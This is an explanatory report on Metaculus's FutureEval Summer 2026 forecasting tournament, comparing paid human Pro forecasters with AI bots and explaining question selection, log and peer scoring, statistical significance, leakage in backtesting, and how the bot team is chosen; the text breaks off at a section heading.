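# FutureEval Summer 2026: How Professional Forecasters and AI Bots Compared

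## What FutureEval is and what happened in Summer 2026

FutureEval is a series of forecasting tournaments in which the online platform Metaculus asks AI programs and people with strong forecasting records the same questions about future events. In the Summer 2026 season, a team of ten of these people, who are paid by Metaculus, finished ahead of a team of the ten best programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026) published this result for Metaculus on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Scores varied so much from question to question that such a small lead doesn't show which team was actually better.

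The score is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between forecasting 50.13% and 50% on an event that then happens. The human team had led by roughly 9 to 20 points in the four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The best individual humans still did well this summer against a field of 274 programs. When Wilson ranked people and programs on a single list, people held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the Spring 2026 season.

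### Questions, forecasts and Metaculus

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and published rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters answer with a probability. One question from 2024 was whether China's youth unemployment rate would be above 18.0% for August of that year. According to Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, the human professionals gave this a 6% probability and the AI bots gave it 62%, and the rate was above 18%. The professionals had relied on the usual seasonal decline, while the bots had allowed for a sharp July rise to continue.

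If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, about six in every hundred events rated at 6% will happen, and this may have been one of the six. On a single question, the forecast based on weaker research can even score better. The professionals gave a 0.7% chance that a Metaculus program would reach the top 100 in a contest in early 2025, having seen that two such programs ranked 277th and 299th at the time. The programs failed to find those rankings and gave 81%, based only on optimism about AI progress. A Metaculus program did reach the top 100. Metaculus picked out both cases as unusually large wins for the programs, so neither is typical. Separating skill from luck requires an average over many questions, and even a hundred may be too few when the difference between forecasters is small.

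The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technologies such as AI. Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. According to its *FAQ*, users state probabilities directly instead of buying and selling shares in an outcome, as they would in a prediction market. Metaculus scores the forecasts once it has resolved the question, meaning settled it by the published criteria.

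Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction. For a yes-or-no question, this is the median (middle value) of users' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. It excludes bots by default. Individual errors tend to cancel out, provided the whole crowd does not lean the same way. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* notes that the community prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's overall leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. The professionals are a harder test than the average user, but the community prediction is also hard to beat.

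### The people and the programs

Metaculus chooses and pays Pro Forecasters, or Pros, for their accuracy and clear reasoning. It recruits them mainly from the top of its own rankings, using a combined measure that gives the most weight to accuracy relative to other users but also counts the quality of written comments. Candidates need at least 75 resolved questions across several subjects, a year's experience, and a willingness to disagree politely with their peers. People who have proved themselves elsewhere can also become Pros.

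The actual Pros far exceed these minimum requirements. In July 2026 Metaculus replied to a critic who had said the selection favoured whoever "ran hottest last quarter". It said that every Pro had at least 176 resolved questions and that the median Pro had more than 900. It also estimated that each had ranked in at least the top 0.1% of forecasters on the platform. A lucky streak is unlikely to last over 900 questions, so the criticism looks wrong for the typical Pro.

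"Pro" and "superforecaster" are separate titles awarded by different organisations, though the two groups may overlap. Superforecasters are people whom past tournaments have identified as among the most accurate forecasters, an idea that comes from research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. The distinction matters when comparing results because FutureEval compares AI with Pros, while ForecastBench, the benchmark behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, uses superforecasters.

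A bot is a program that uses one or more large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to research a question and submit a forecast. Startups, nonprofits, independent researchers and students build bots. Under the rules Metaculus set for the Spring 2026 season, no human may help a bot with a question, and each forecast must come with a comment giving the bot's reasoning. Bot makers must also let Metaculus inspect their code, but the makers can improve a bot between questions, for instance by switching to a newer model.

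A bot maker mostly writes the scaffold, which is the code around the language model that runs searches, asks for several forecasts, checks them and combines them. The model has no news from after its training data ends, so without search a bot would forecast from old information. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), a summary of research up to May, estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but only when the model is already among the best.

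This makes it hard to tell from a bot's rank alone whether its performance comes from the model or the scaffold. Metaculus therefore runs its own Metac Bots, which share one simple prompt (the written instructions to the model) so that different language models can be compared. It ran 65 of them in the Spring 2026 season. A typical Metac Bot searches the internet, runs a prompt of about 30 lines through the model five times and submits a combination of the five answers. The bots are named after their components. For example, metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, with news from the search service AskNews. Metac Bots appear in the tournament rankings but cannot win prizes.

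### The parts of FutureEval

Metaculus launched FutureEval in the third quarter of 2024 under the name AI Forecasting Benchmark, with the first of four quarterly tournaments worth $30,000 each. It introduced the current name on 12 February 2026, according to its dated list of posts. Since Fall 2025 each season has lasted about four months, longer than the quarterly tournaments of 2024.

The main bot tournament now runs three times a year, with a $50,000 prize pool each time. For Summer 2026, Metaculus planned 300 to 500 questions, some written for the tournament and some taken from the main site. The first was due to open on 18 May and the last a few weeks before 1 September. New bots could join at any point. They started with zero points, which is the middle of the table because the score compares each participant with the average of the others.

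Bot makers who want feedback sooner than a four-month season allows can enter MiniBench, a two-week contest with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. It also lets newcomers test their bots for bugs. Software writes and resolves all the questions, which Metaculus expects to make the results somewhat noisier. Three main seasons and roughly 26 MiniBenches a year account for the $175,000 in annual prizes that Metaculus advertises.

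Metaculus also runs a separate, continuous model leaderboard. It runs the major language models with its fixed prompt on most open questions on the site and updates the ranking as answers come in. Scores are relative to that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which is set to zero. Only forecasts from a model's first year count, because models tend to get worse at forecasting as their training data ages. The leaderboard is the better guide to which model forecasts well under equal conditions, but it cannot show how well the best bots do because it leaves out everything their makers have built around the models.

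The remaining part of FutureEval is its human baselines. Some tournament questions also appear on the main site, so bots can be compared with the community prediction, and the Pros forecast a subset of around 100 questions per season. The Summer result of 0.26 points comes from the comparison with the Pros. Metaculus picks the team of ten bots by ranking them on questions that the Pros do not see, so that a bot cannot get onto the team through good luck on the questions used in the comparison.

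### What "not significant" means

Wilson gave the Summer margin a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would put them at least 0.26 points apart, in either direction, in about 94 seasons out of 100. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.935 as a 93.5% probability that the teams are equal.

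A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured average that indicates how far off that average might be. If the season were repeated many times and the range calculated each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. In Spring 2026, the bot team's average score against the Pro team was −1.25, where a negative number means the bots did worse, and the interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference between the teams, but also with a Pro lead of almost five points or a bot lead of more than two.

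So a result that is "not significant" does not mean that the teams are equal, because the test may be too imprecise to detect a real gap. Metaculus likewise warned readers not to take its Spring result for a tie. Showing that bots and Pros are equally good would require a narrow interval around zero and some agreement on how small a gap must be not to matter.

### Why measure this, and who has a stake

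Many AI tests use fixed questions with known answers, which can end up in the text that companies train their models on, so a high score may reflect memory. A question about next month's petrol price has no answer yet to memorise. Metaculus also argues that forecasting questions are hard to exhaust. An ordinary test stops distinguishing between models once they get close to full marks, but forecasting question writers can always ask about something narrower or further in the future. A bot could still do well by copying the Pros' forecasts if it could read them, so Metaculus kept them hidden in Spring 2026.

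Measuring the accuracy of AI forecasts is also useful in practice. Governments, companies and charities regularly act on forecasts, often without putting numbers on them, and some already ask AI systems for advice. If a model rates a risk as too unlikely to worry about, it helps to know how often such ratings have been right. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A bot of similar accuracy would make forecasts affordable for many decisions that could never justify hiring such a team.

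Metaculus has a commercial interest in how the Pros compare with bots, because it sells the Pros' services. It also selects the Pros, writes many of the questions, decides how they resolve and publishes the analysis. Its page for prospective clients, *Pro Forecasters*, offers forecasts with written reasoning and describes monthly reports on respiratory disease for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. A finding that bots match the Pros would be awkward for that business. This interest may have influenced the title of the Summer report, which includes "Pros Beat Bots" although chance could easily produce the margin. However, the report's first finding is that the lead was not significant, and Metaculus has published the narrowing of the gap in full, which one would not expect from a company protecting a product.

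Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a different kind of stake, since they donate credits that let bot makers use their models for free. OpenAI and Anthropic have donated credits since the first tournament in 2024. AskNews supports search through a partnership. Nothing Metaculus has published indicates that this support gives the companies a say in how questions resolve, but it may well affect which models people build on. Before the Summer season, Metaculus noted that OpenAI credits had been running out faster than the others and that it would probably ask participants to use fewer of them. The mix of models in the best bots therefore depends partly on which ones were free to use, so a company's share of that mix is weak evidence of how well its models forecast.

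## How the questions are chosen and put to humans and bots

Metaculus starts a new season of its main bot tournament every January, May and September. It planned to start the Summer 2026 season on 18 May with few questions in the first week or two, so that late entrants would miss little. Metaculus documented the Spring 2026 season in much more detail. It planned no new question types "or other similar changes" for Summer, so the Spring procedure is probably a good guide to the Summer one.

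The Spring season ran from 7 January to 15 April. Metaculus put 327 questions to the bots, annulled 30 and scored the other 297. The Pros answered 100 of the same questions, and 99 of those counted.

### What the questions look like

According to Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, most of the Spring questions were to come from its main site. The question writers Metaculus employs mostly avoid entertainment, a common subject on prediction markets, and favour subjects such as economics, elections, epidemics, climate and AI.

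In Spring, 56% of the questions were binary, with a Yes or No answer. One asked whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer was Yes.

Another 31% were numeric. One asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Forecasters have to spread 100% of probability over the range of possible prices rather than give a single best guess, and they do well if they put a lot of it close to the true figure.

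The remaining 13% were multiple choice. For example, forecasters had to predict where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record worldwide, according to the US weather and ocean agency NOAA. They divided their probability among four options: warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and lower. The correct answer was second or third.

About 67% of the binary questions resolved No, close to the roughly 70% on the main site. Many questions ask whether something will change by a deadline, and often it doesn't. For example, in early 2025 the Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend the Super Bowl, partly because he had gone in the two previous years. The bots gave 20%, and he did not attend. Metaculus attributed the bots' success to their giving more weight to the status quo.

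A forecaster can score much better by generally leaning towards No, without knowing anything about the subject. On the scale Metaculus uses to compare the two teams, answering 33% to every binary question in Spring would have beaten answering 50% by about 6 points per question, which is several times the Pros' lead that season. Experienced forecasters and good bots both account for this pattern, so the comparison between them depends on what they can add to it.

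### Two timetables

Each week in Spring, Metaculus released a new set of questions to the bots, one every two hours, day and night. Each stayed open for 90 minutes. At that rate, releasing 327 questions across the season would take about two days a week.

The first season was less strict. Metaculus (2024) gave bots 24 hours for each question and counted only their last forecast. Five to ten questions opened at the same time every morning, and bot makers could start their programs by hand. For early 2025, Metaculus introduced random opening times and cut some windows to an hour or two to keep humans from influencing the forecasts. Someone who wanted to add their own opinions to a bot's answers would now have to be at the computer repeatedly at odd hours, such as four in the morning.

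The Pros worked at a slower pace than the bots, with about seven questions a week and three days for each. Metaculus drew these questions at random from those it was about to give the bots, with some adjustments to spread out the work. Without random selection, Metaculus could have favored, even unintentionally, the kinds of question that people do well on.

Each question was open to the Pros for three days and to the bots for the last hour and a half of that period. The comparison used the forecasts standing at the close. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, because Metaculus kept the Pro tournament private for the whole season and hid the bots' forecasts while questions were open.

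If the Pros' forecasts had not been kept secret, the rules might have allowed bots to copy them. The 2024 rules, which Metaculus published with the first tournament, let a bot use anything generally available to human forecasters, including public forecasts on Metaculus or elsewhere. Bots and Pros could therefore both look up the odds on a prediction market if one covered the same event, so the bots may still have drawn on some human judgement.

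### Settling the answer

After a question's deadline, Metaculus checks the source named in the question and settles the answer. Under the rules, Metaculus has the final say. If events have made the wording ambiguous, or another fault prevents a fair answer, Metaculus annuls the question and nobody gains or loses points.

In Spring, Metaculus annulled 29 of the 227 questions that only the bots answered, about 13%, but just one of the 100 that the Pros also answered. If the Pros' questions had been a random sample, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. Perhaps the Pros noticed faulty wording in their discussions early enough for Metaculus to fix it, or perhaps Metaculus took more care over the questions it was paying people to answer. The shared questions seem to have been clearer than the rest. This doesn't obviously favour either team, since both answered the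 same 99 remaining questions, but it makes the comparison less informative about how they cope with badly worded questions.

### Were the conditions equal?

The Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in the comments under each question. If one of them spotted an awkward clause in the fine print, the other nine could correct their forecasts within minutes, whereas a bot that misread the clause had no one to point out the error. Discussion can also lead people to share the same mistake, and a team forecast works best when its members' errors differ. But the bots are hardly independent either, since many use the same few language models and search services. On balance the discussion probably helped the Pros, but it complicates the ranking of individuals, because a Pro's personal score may partly reflect another Pro's research.

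The Pros gained less than one might expect from having three days to forecast when the bots had an hour and a half. They were working on several questions at once and no doubt had other things to do, while a bot can run its searches and produce several forecasts in minutes. Metaculus (2026), in a May review of its own analyses and other research, reported that the prize-winning bots of Fall 2025 called a language model about 28 times per question, which fits easily into 90 minutes.

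The short window hurt the bots more when something broke. If a search service was down or a program produced an answer in the wrong format, there was little time to try again. Seven of the ten Pros have scores on all 99 shared questions in Spring, and the other three each missed one to three. Among the bots, the tournament winner, GreeneiBot2, missed five, and another strong bot, Preseen-Chestnut, missed 28. The team forecast used only the members who answered, so a missed question made the bot team smaller but did not count as a wrong answer.

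The bots had the advantage of answering last. A Pro who researched a question on the first day had to come back before the close to account for new information, and the close could fall in the middle of the night. A bot started its search at most 90 minutes before the deadline. Two extra days of news would rarely change much for a monthly gasoline price, but they could settle a question about a court ruling expected that week. How much this helped the bots overall depends on how often the Pros went back to revise their forecasts.

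Bot makers could also keep improving their programs during the season, while Metaculus's own Metac Bots stayed the same throughout. People also learn from their mistakes over four months, which makes the updates less unfair than they may seem. However, a maker might use an update to pass on a personal opinion about a particular question. The 2024 rules therefore banned makers from checking how their bot answered an open or upcoming question and then changing the bot in response, though they could test it on questions that had already closed. The ban is hard to enforce because a maker can test a bot in private. But to gain much by cheating, a maker would have to do it on many questions, and also on the ones Metaculus used to choose the bot team.

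People draw their forecasts for numeric questions on a screen, while bots send theirs as a list of numbers, which lets bots submit shapes that would be hard to draw. For example, the number of aircraft Airbus delivers in a month must be a whole number, but Metaculus at first treated a question about it as if any value between 0 and 150 were possible. A bot could raise its score by putting all its probability on the whole numbers and none on the gaps between them, even if it knew no more about Airbus than anyone else. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky curve a "porcupine distribution". When it finds such questions, it converts them to a format that accepts only whole numbers.

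For Spring, Metaculus also lowered the maximum probability a bot could place on one narrow slice of the range from 59% to 20%, to match the limit for people. Its system still rejected forecasts that put almost nothing inside the permitted range, so bots avoided the penalty for their worst numeric answers. The form for people doesn't accept such answers either. Metaculus saw the problem mostly in its own bots with weaker models, so the effect on a team of the ten best was probably slight.

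### Pros who use AI

Metaculus bans human help for bots but has no general ban on AI help for humans. Its competition rules let people use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit "reflect their own decisions and understanding" (Metaculus, 2025), though a particular contest can have separate terms that override these rules. Metaculus wrote in its May 2026 review that human forecasters, "including Pros, use LLMs too".

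The Pro team could therefore forecast with AI help. Its members could ask a chatbot to find past cases or to argue against their first estimate, and then keep whatever seemed sound. If such a team beats the bots, human judgement may still be adding something to what AI can do alone. A close result is harder to interpret. The bots may have become as good as expert judgement, or the gap may be narrowing partly because the Pros now rely on the same models.

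In the same review, Metaculus cited an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The benefit to a Pro in 2026 could be quite different, because today's models are much stronger but an excellent forecaster has less room to improve. To measure it, Metaculus would need a second group of Pros who agreed to work without AI, but it had only one group of ten.

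### Why the answers must not exist yet

Backtesting, or testing bots on questions that have already resolved, is much quicker than testing them on open questions. A researcher could ask a model to forecast a thousand resolved questions as if it were still the day they opened, and have results by the evening. The main weakness of backtesting is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model.

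The simplest way for a model to learn the answer to a question is through training, when some of its training text dates from after the event. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a study described in Metaculus' review, found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know. The Brier score is the squared distance between a probability and what happened, so lower is better. Researchers can use only questions that resolved after a model's training data ends, but they may have the wrong end date.

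Answers can also leak through search. A researcher can restrict a bot to articles from before the question opened, but search engines sometimes misdate pages. The developers of AIA Forecaster found this problem in 1.65% of search results in their own backtest. At that rate, a bot that reads 50 results per question would see at least one leak on more than half of its questions, if the leaks were scattered at random. One article that mentions the outcome in passing can make a hard question easy, and a few dozen such articles can make an ordinary bot look excellent. This is why Metaculus distrusts most published claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters.

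A bot can't have stored or found the answer to a question about the future, because the answer doesn't exist yet. If a hint appears before the question closes, finding it is part of the skill the tournament is meant to measure. Backtesting is still useful for developing bots if the cutoff date is strict, and it has produced several strong ones. But Metaculus objects to treating backtest results as proof that a bot equals the best humans.

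Testing on live questions delays the results. Most Spring questions were due to resolve by 8 May, and the slowest had until the end of the month. The full analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), came out on 2 September, when the Summer season's questions were already due to have closed.

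## How a forecast is scored

When a question resolves, Metaculus turns each forecast into points. The simplest rule would award the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 80% would earn 0.8 if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. This rule would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of whether a fair die will land on six. The true chance is about 17%, and a forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 on average. A forecaster who says 5% earns 0.80, and one who says 0% would earn even more.

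A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best average score by saying what they really believe. Every Metaculus score derives from the log score, a proper rule that takes the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 100% on that outcome scores 0, 50% scores −0.69 and 10% scores −2.30. The score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Under this rule, a forecast of 17% on the die question averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% and about −0.50 for 30%.

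### Why the log score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states the probability q. If the belief is right, the average log score will be

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It equals zero only when p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. The slope is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the average score is highest when the stated probability equals the believed one.

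Under the simple rule, the average score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is a straight line in q with no peak in the middle, so the forecaster does best by forecasting 0% or 100%.

### The price of a confident mistake

Metaculus multiplies its scores by 100 because most users in a survey preferred that scale. On this scale, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster about 0.9 points if the event happens and loses 230 if it does not. A forecaster who gave 1% to an event that occurs also ends up 230 points behind one who gave 10%. The gap is the same because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities given to the actual outcome, which differ by a factor of ten in both cases.

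In a real case from Metaculus's 2024 methodology, *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, a Metaculus bot gave "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. "Rockstar" won, and the Metaculus bot scored −383 on that question relative to the other bots.

A forecaster who is right to say 1% makes up for the penalty over many questions. Saying 1% instead of 10% gains about 9.5 points each time the event doesn't happen. If such events happen 1% of the time, the 1% forecast scores about 7 points more per question on average. The two forecasts score equally on average if the events happen about 4% of the time. But a single 230-point loss would lower the average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, and a bot maker can limit such losses by capping how extreme the bot's forecasts can be.

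### Peer scores

A log score depends as much on the question as on the forecaster. On one version of the score, a forecast of 50% gets 0 and the best possible score is 100. The bot team's average on this version fell from 62 to 29 between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Metaculus did not think the bots had got worse, because it had deliberately asked more questions with uncertain answers. Even a perfect forecaster can only average 0 on events that are truly 50–50.

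A peer score deals with this by comparing forecasters on the same question. The formula, from an April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, amounts to this:

peer score = 100 × (ln of the forecaster's probability − average ln of the others' probabilities)

The score uses the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. The natural log of the first forecast, ln 0.8, is −0.22. The logs of the other two are −0.51 and −0.92, which average −0.71. The first forecaster's score is the difference, 0.49, multiplied by 100, or 49 points.

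| Forecast | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +49 | −90 |
| 60% | +6 | +14 |
| 40% | −55 | +75 |

The scores on a question sum to zero, apart from rounding, because every point one forecaster gains over another is a point the other loses. The average score is therefore zero.

The forecaster in the middle gains whichever way the question resolves. Extreme forecasts lose more when they are wrong than they gain when they are right, which lowers the average that the middle forecaster is compared with. This is partly why the community prediction, a median, has an average peer score of 14.8 on the main site. Metaculus describes 14.8 as very good against its users but warns that the same score means something different in the bot tournament, where the competitors are different. A bot's peer score can fall even if it forecasts as well as it did last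 season, because the other bots have improved.

On most of the site, Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. Someone who starts halfway through gets zero for the first half, and someone who stops updating is still scored on their old forecast. This encourages people to keep their forecasts current, but it would be a poor way to compare Pros who have three days with bots that have 90 minutes. In Spring 2026, Metaculus scored the bot and Pro tournaments with spot peer scores, which count only the forecast standing when the question closes. A Pro could enter a rough guess on the first day without hurting their score, as long as they replaced it with a better forecast before the question closed.

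### Head-to-head scores

With only two participants, the peer score reduces to a single ratio:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

If a yes-or-no question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to No. On a multiple-choice question, it uses the probabilities they gave to the correct option.

Two questions from the fourth quarter of 2024, when the bot "team" was a single bot, show how this works. One asked whether the lowest temperature in Miami that December would stay at or above the highest in Anchorage. The bot said 12%, the Pros said 86%, and the answer was Yes, so the bot scored −197. The other asked whether at least two million Alabama residents would be living in drought at the end of the year. The bot said 37%, the Pros said 91%, and the answer was No, so the bot scored +195. The forecasts differed by 74 percentage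 points on Miami and 54 on Alabama, but the scores are almost the same size because in both cases one side gave about seven times as much probability as the other to what happened.

The size of each win matters as well as the number of wins. In Spring 2026 the Pro team had the better score on 64% of the questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead on average, because many of the bot team's wins were larger.

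The head-to-head score also leaves out any question that only one side answered. In September 2024, the bot that had missed on "Rockstar" ranked 40th among the bots but first in the head-to-head comparison with the Pros, who had not forecast that question. Metaculus attributed differences like this mostly to noise, which is a good reason not to read much into one bot's head-to-head score after a few dozen questions.

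### From points to probabilities

An average head-to-head score can be interpreted in two ways. The first assumes that every event happens and that the bots always give it a lower probability than the Pros do. If the Pros forecast 70% each time, Wilson's Summer 2026 figure of −0.26 would mean that the bots forecast 69.8%. The figure of −20.03 for the second quarter of 2025 would mean that they forecast 57.3%.

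Real teams don't differ in such a regular way. Metaculus offered another comparison for the score of −8.9 in the fourth quarter of 2024. On events that really are 50–50, a forecaster who says either 30% or 70% at random would trail a perfect forecaster, who says 50%, by about 9 points per question. The last column of the table extends this comparison to the other scores.

| Average score of the bot team | Same as saying this when the Pros say 70% and the event happens | Same as saying one of these at random when the true chance is 50% |
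|---|---|---|
| −0.26 (Summer 2026) | 69.8% | 46% or 54% |
| −1.25 (Spring 2026) | 69.1% | 42% or 58% |
| −8.9 (fourth quarter of 2024) | 64.0% | 30% or 70% |
| −20.03 (second quarter of 2025) | 57.3% | 21% or 79% |

A gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the difference between 69.8% and 70%, which is too small to notice, or to an error of four percentage points on every question, which is large enough to see. The two are equivalent because small errors lose few points under the log score. Around 50%, doubling an error makes the loss about four times as large. So a small average gap doesn't imply that the teams gave nearly identical forecasts. They may have disagreed quite a lot, with the gains and losses cancelling out.

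### Numeric questions

On a numeric question, any exact value has a probability of effectively zero. Metaculus therefore takes the logarithm of the probability density at the true value, which is the height of the forecaster's curve at that point. A flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1.

Suppose the range for April's petrol price ran from $3 to $5. A forecaster who spread 80% of the probability evenly between $4.00 and $4.20, a tenth of the range, would have a density of 8 there, and one who spread 40% evenly over the same interval would have a density of 4. The true price, $4.103, is in that interval, so the first forecaster would score 69 points more than the second (100 × ln 2).

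Only the height at the true value affects the score. If a third forecaster had put 80% between $3.80 and $4.00, a fourth had put 80% between $3.00 and $3.20, and each had spread the rest evenly elsewhere, both would get the same low score, even though one came within about ten cents and the other was off by about a dollar. Metaculus considered rules that give credit for being close, but its users were split, and it kept the existing method, which is simpler. When the true value lies outside the range, Metaculus scores the question like a yes-or-no one, using the total probability the forecaster placed beyond that end of the range.

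Numeric scores can vary more widely than yes-or-no scores, and Metaculus appears to halve them. Its peer score formula doesn't include this step. But Metaculus allows densities from 0.01 to about 35, so the formula gives a maximum of 100 × ln(35 ÷ 0.01), or about 816, and the highest peer score Metaculus lists for numeric questions is 408, half that. Metaculus explicitly divides by two in another of its scores, to give numeric and yes-or-no questions similar averages. A head-to-head score is a peer score with two participants, so it is probably halved too, which would reduce the 69 points in the petrol example to 35.

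This choice could matter in a close season. In Spring 2026, the bot team led by 3.47 points on numeric questions and trailed on the other two types. If the 3.47 is a halved figure, counting numeric questions in full would have erased more than half of the Pros' overall lead of 1.25. A few dozen numeric questions are too few to show that bots are better at them, but enough for the scale to affect a margin this small.

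### Two faults in numeric scoring

The spikes of a "porcupine" forecast earned bots extra points because density is probability divided by width. Suppose a bot gives a 10% chance to exactly 60 Airbus deliveries and spreads it evenly from 59.5 to 60.5. Squeezing the same 10% into half that width would double the height of the curve at 60 and gain the bot up to 69 points, or 35 after halving.

Once Metaculus converts such a question to its discrete type, it scores the probability of each whole number directly, so the 10% counts as 10% however the bot draws its curve. This works well for questions with up to about 200 possible answers, but someone has to notice the problem first. Any question that Metaculus failed to convert would have favoured the bots.

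The other fault is that bots escape the penalty for forecasts almost entirely outside a question's range, because Metaculus rejects them to avoid extremely bad scores. If Metaculus accepted such a forecast and the true value fell inside the range, the forecast's density at that value would be close to the minimum of 0.01. Against a rival with a density of 4, the bot would lose about 600 points, or 300 after halving. But a bot that doesn't submit again after a rejection has no forecast on the question and scores zero, the same as an average participant.

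Metaculus has since reduced the problem, at least for its own bots, by changing their shared prompt to handle the ends of the range better. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus acknowledged that the prompt used that season did not mention the ends of the range.

### Why rankings use the sum

Metaculus ranks the bots by the sum of their spot peer scores. An average would reward luck, although it would seem fairer to a bot that joined late or had technical trouble. When Metaculus first ranked its users by average peer score, the winners had each answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40.

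The same thing would have happened on a smaller scale in Spring 2026. Two bots, winstonBot and futuresearch, had average scores high enough for the top five but had answered only 137 and 51 of the 297 questions. Ranked by the sum of their scores, they came 21st and 41st. They may have been excellent forecasters, but a high average over 51 questions is weak evidence of that.

A sum has the drawback of measuring reliability along with accuracy. GreeneiBot2 won the season by 149 points at an average of 18.9 per question, so it would have lost first place if it had missed about eight more questions. Weak bots can also benefit from skipping questions, since a bot that is likely to do worse than average on a question gets a zero if it skips it. *Scoring Rules*, an overview of scoring methods, points out a similar weakness at Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, where scoring people relative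 to the crowd encourages them to answer only the questions they think they know more about than others do.

Metaculus uses prize money to create the opposite incentive. Under its standard tournament rules, a participant's share of the prizes is proportional to the square of their total points, so a bot with twice the points earns four times the money. Squaring gives bot makers some reason to gamble, since a lucky season pays disproportionately well. Metaculus considers the rule "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, because the luck then mostly averages out.

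Not all questions are independent, though. Metaculus once asked separately whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. Someone who guessed correctly that it would spread could have scored many times for a single insight. Metaculus therefore gives related questions less weight in the bot rankings. Under the formula it proposed in 2024, each of N logically related questions counts for log₂(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1), so a group of three counts as 1.5 questions and a group of 64 as about six.

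The effect of the weights varies by season. Partway through the first tournament, they moved one Metaculus bot from 13th place to 6th. In Spring 2026, removing the weights would have kept the same bots in the top ten and only swapped the 8th and 10th. The questions shared with the Pros all had full weight.

### The log score and the Brier score

Many forecasting studies instead use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). It is also proper, and it differs from the log score mainly in how it treats probabilities near 0% and 100%.

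Suppose two forecasters each lower their probability for an event by nine percentage points, one from 50% to 41% and the other from 10% to 1%, and the event then happens. The first forecaster's Brier score gets worse by 0.10 and the second's by 0.17, which is not quite twice as much. Under log scoring, the first loses 20 points and the second loses 230, almost twelve times as much.

Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast consequential events that are very unlikely or almost certain. Someone planning for a pandemic needs to know whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The Brier score penalizes confusing the two no more than saying 50.9% when the truth is 50%. Under the log score, the average penalty for the first mistake is about forty times the penalty for the second.

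The disadvantage is that a few confident misses can dominate the result. In a hypothetical set of twenty events that all happen, one forecaster gives 95% to nineteen of them and 0.1% to the last, while a more cautious one gives 75% to all twenty. The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.052 against 0.063, but trails by almost 11 points per question in a Metaculus head-to-head comparison. That gap, which comes entirely from one forecast, is about as large as the Pros' lead over the bots in the third quarter of 2024.

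## How ten forecasts become one, and how individuals rank

Metaculus creates the Pro team and bot team forecasts by combining the forecasts that members submitted individually on each shared question. The choice of members and the method of combination can therefore change a team's score by several points, even if every individual forecast stays the same.

### Picking the ten bots

Every Pro who takes part in a season is on the Pro team. Metaculus picks the bot team from a much larger field, which had 173 entries in Spring 2026 and 274 in Summer. In Spring, it chose the ten bots with the highest total spot peer scores on the 198 scored questions that the Pros were not asked. Metaculus has used this rule since early 2025 and compares it to a qualifying tournament, since the Pros also earned their places on earlier questions.

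If Metaculus instead picked the bots by their scores on the shared questions, their good luck on those questions would count in the comparison with the Pros. The Spring confidence intervals suggest that luck gave a good bot's average score on the shared questions a standard deviation of about 4 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good and their luck had been independent, the ten highest scorers would still have averaged about 8 points above the average for all the bots. Only part of that advantage would carry over to a combined forecast, but the Pros led by just 1.25 points that season.

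Choosing with hindsight would also have changed four of the ten places on the Spring team. CumulativeBot, pgodzinai, laertes and nostreambot were not among the ten best bots on the shared questions, and would have been replaced by cassi, jonahsingerbot, Panshul42 and hypotrochoid-bot.

### Three rules for combining forecasts

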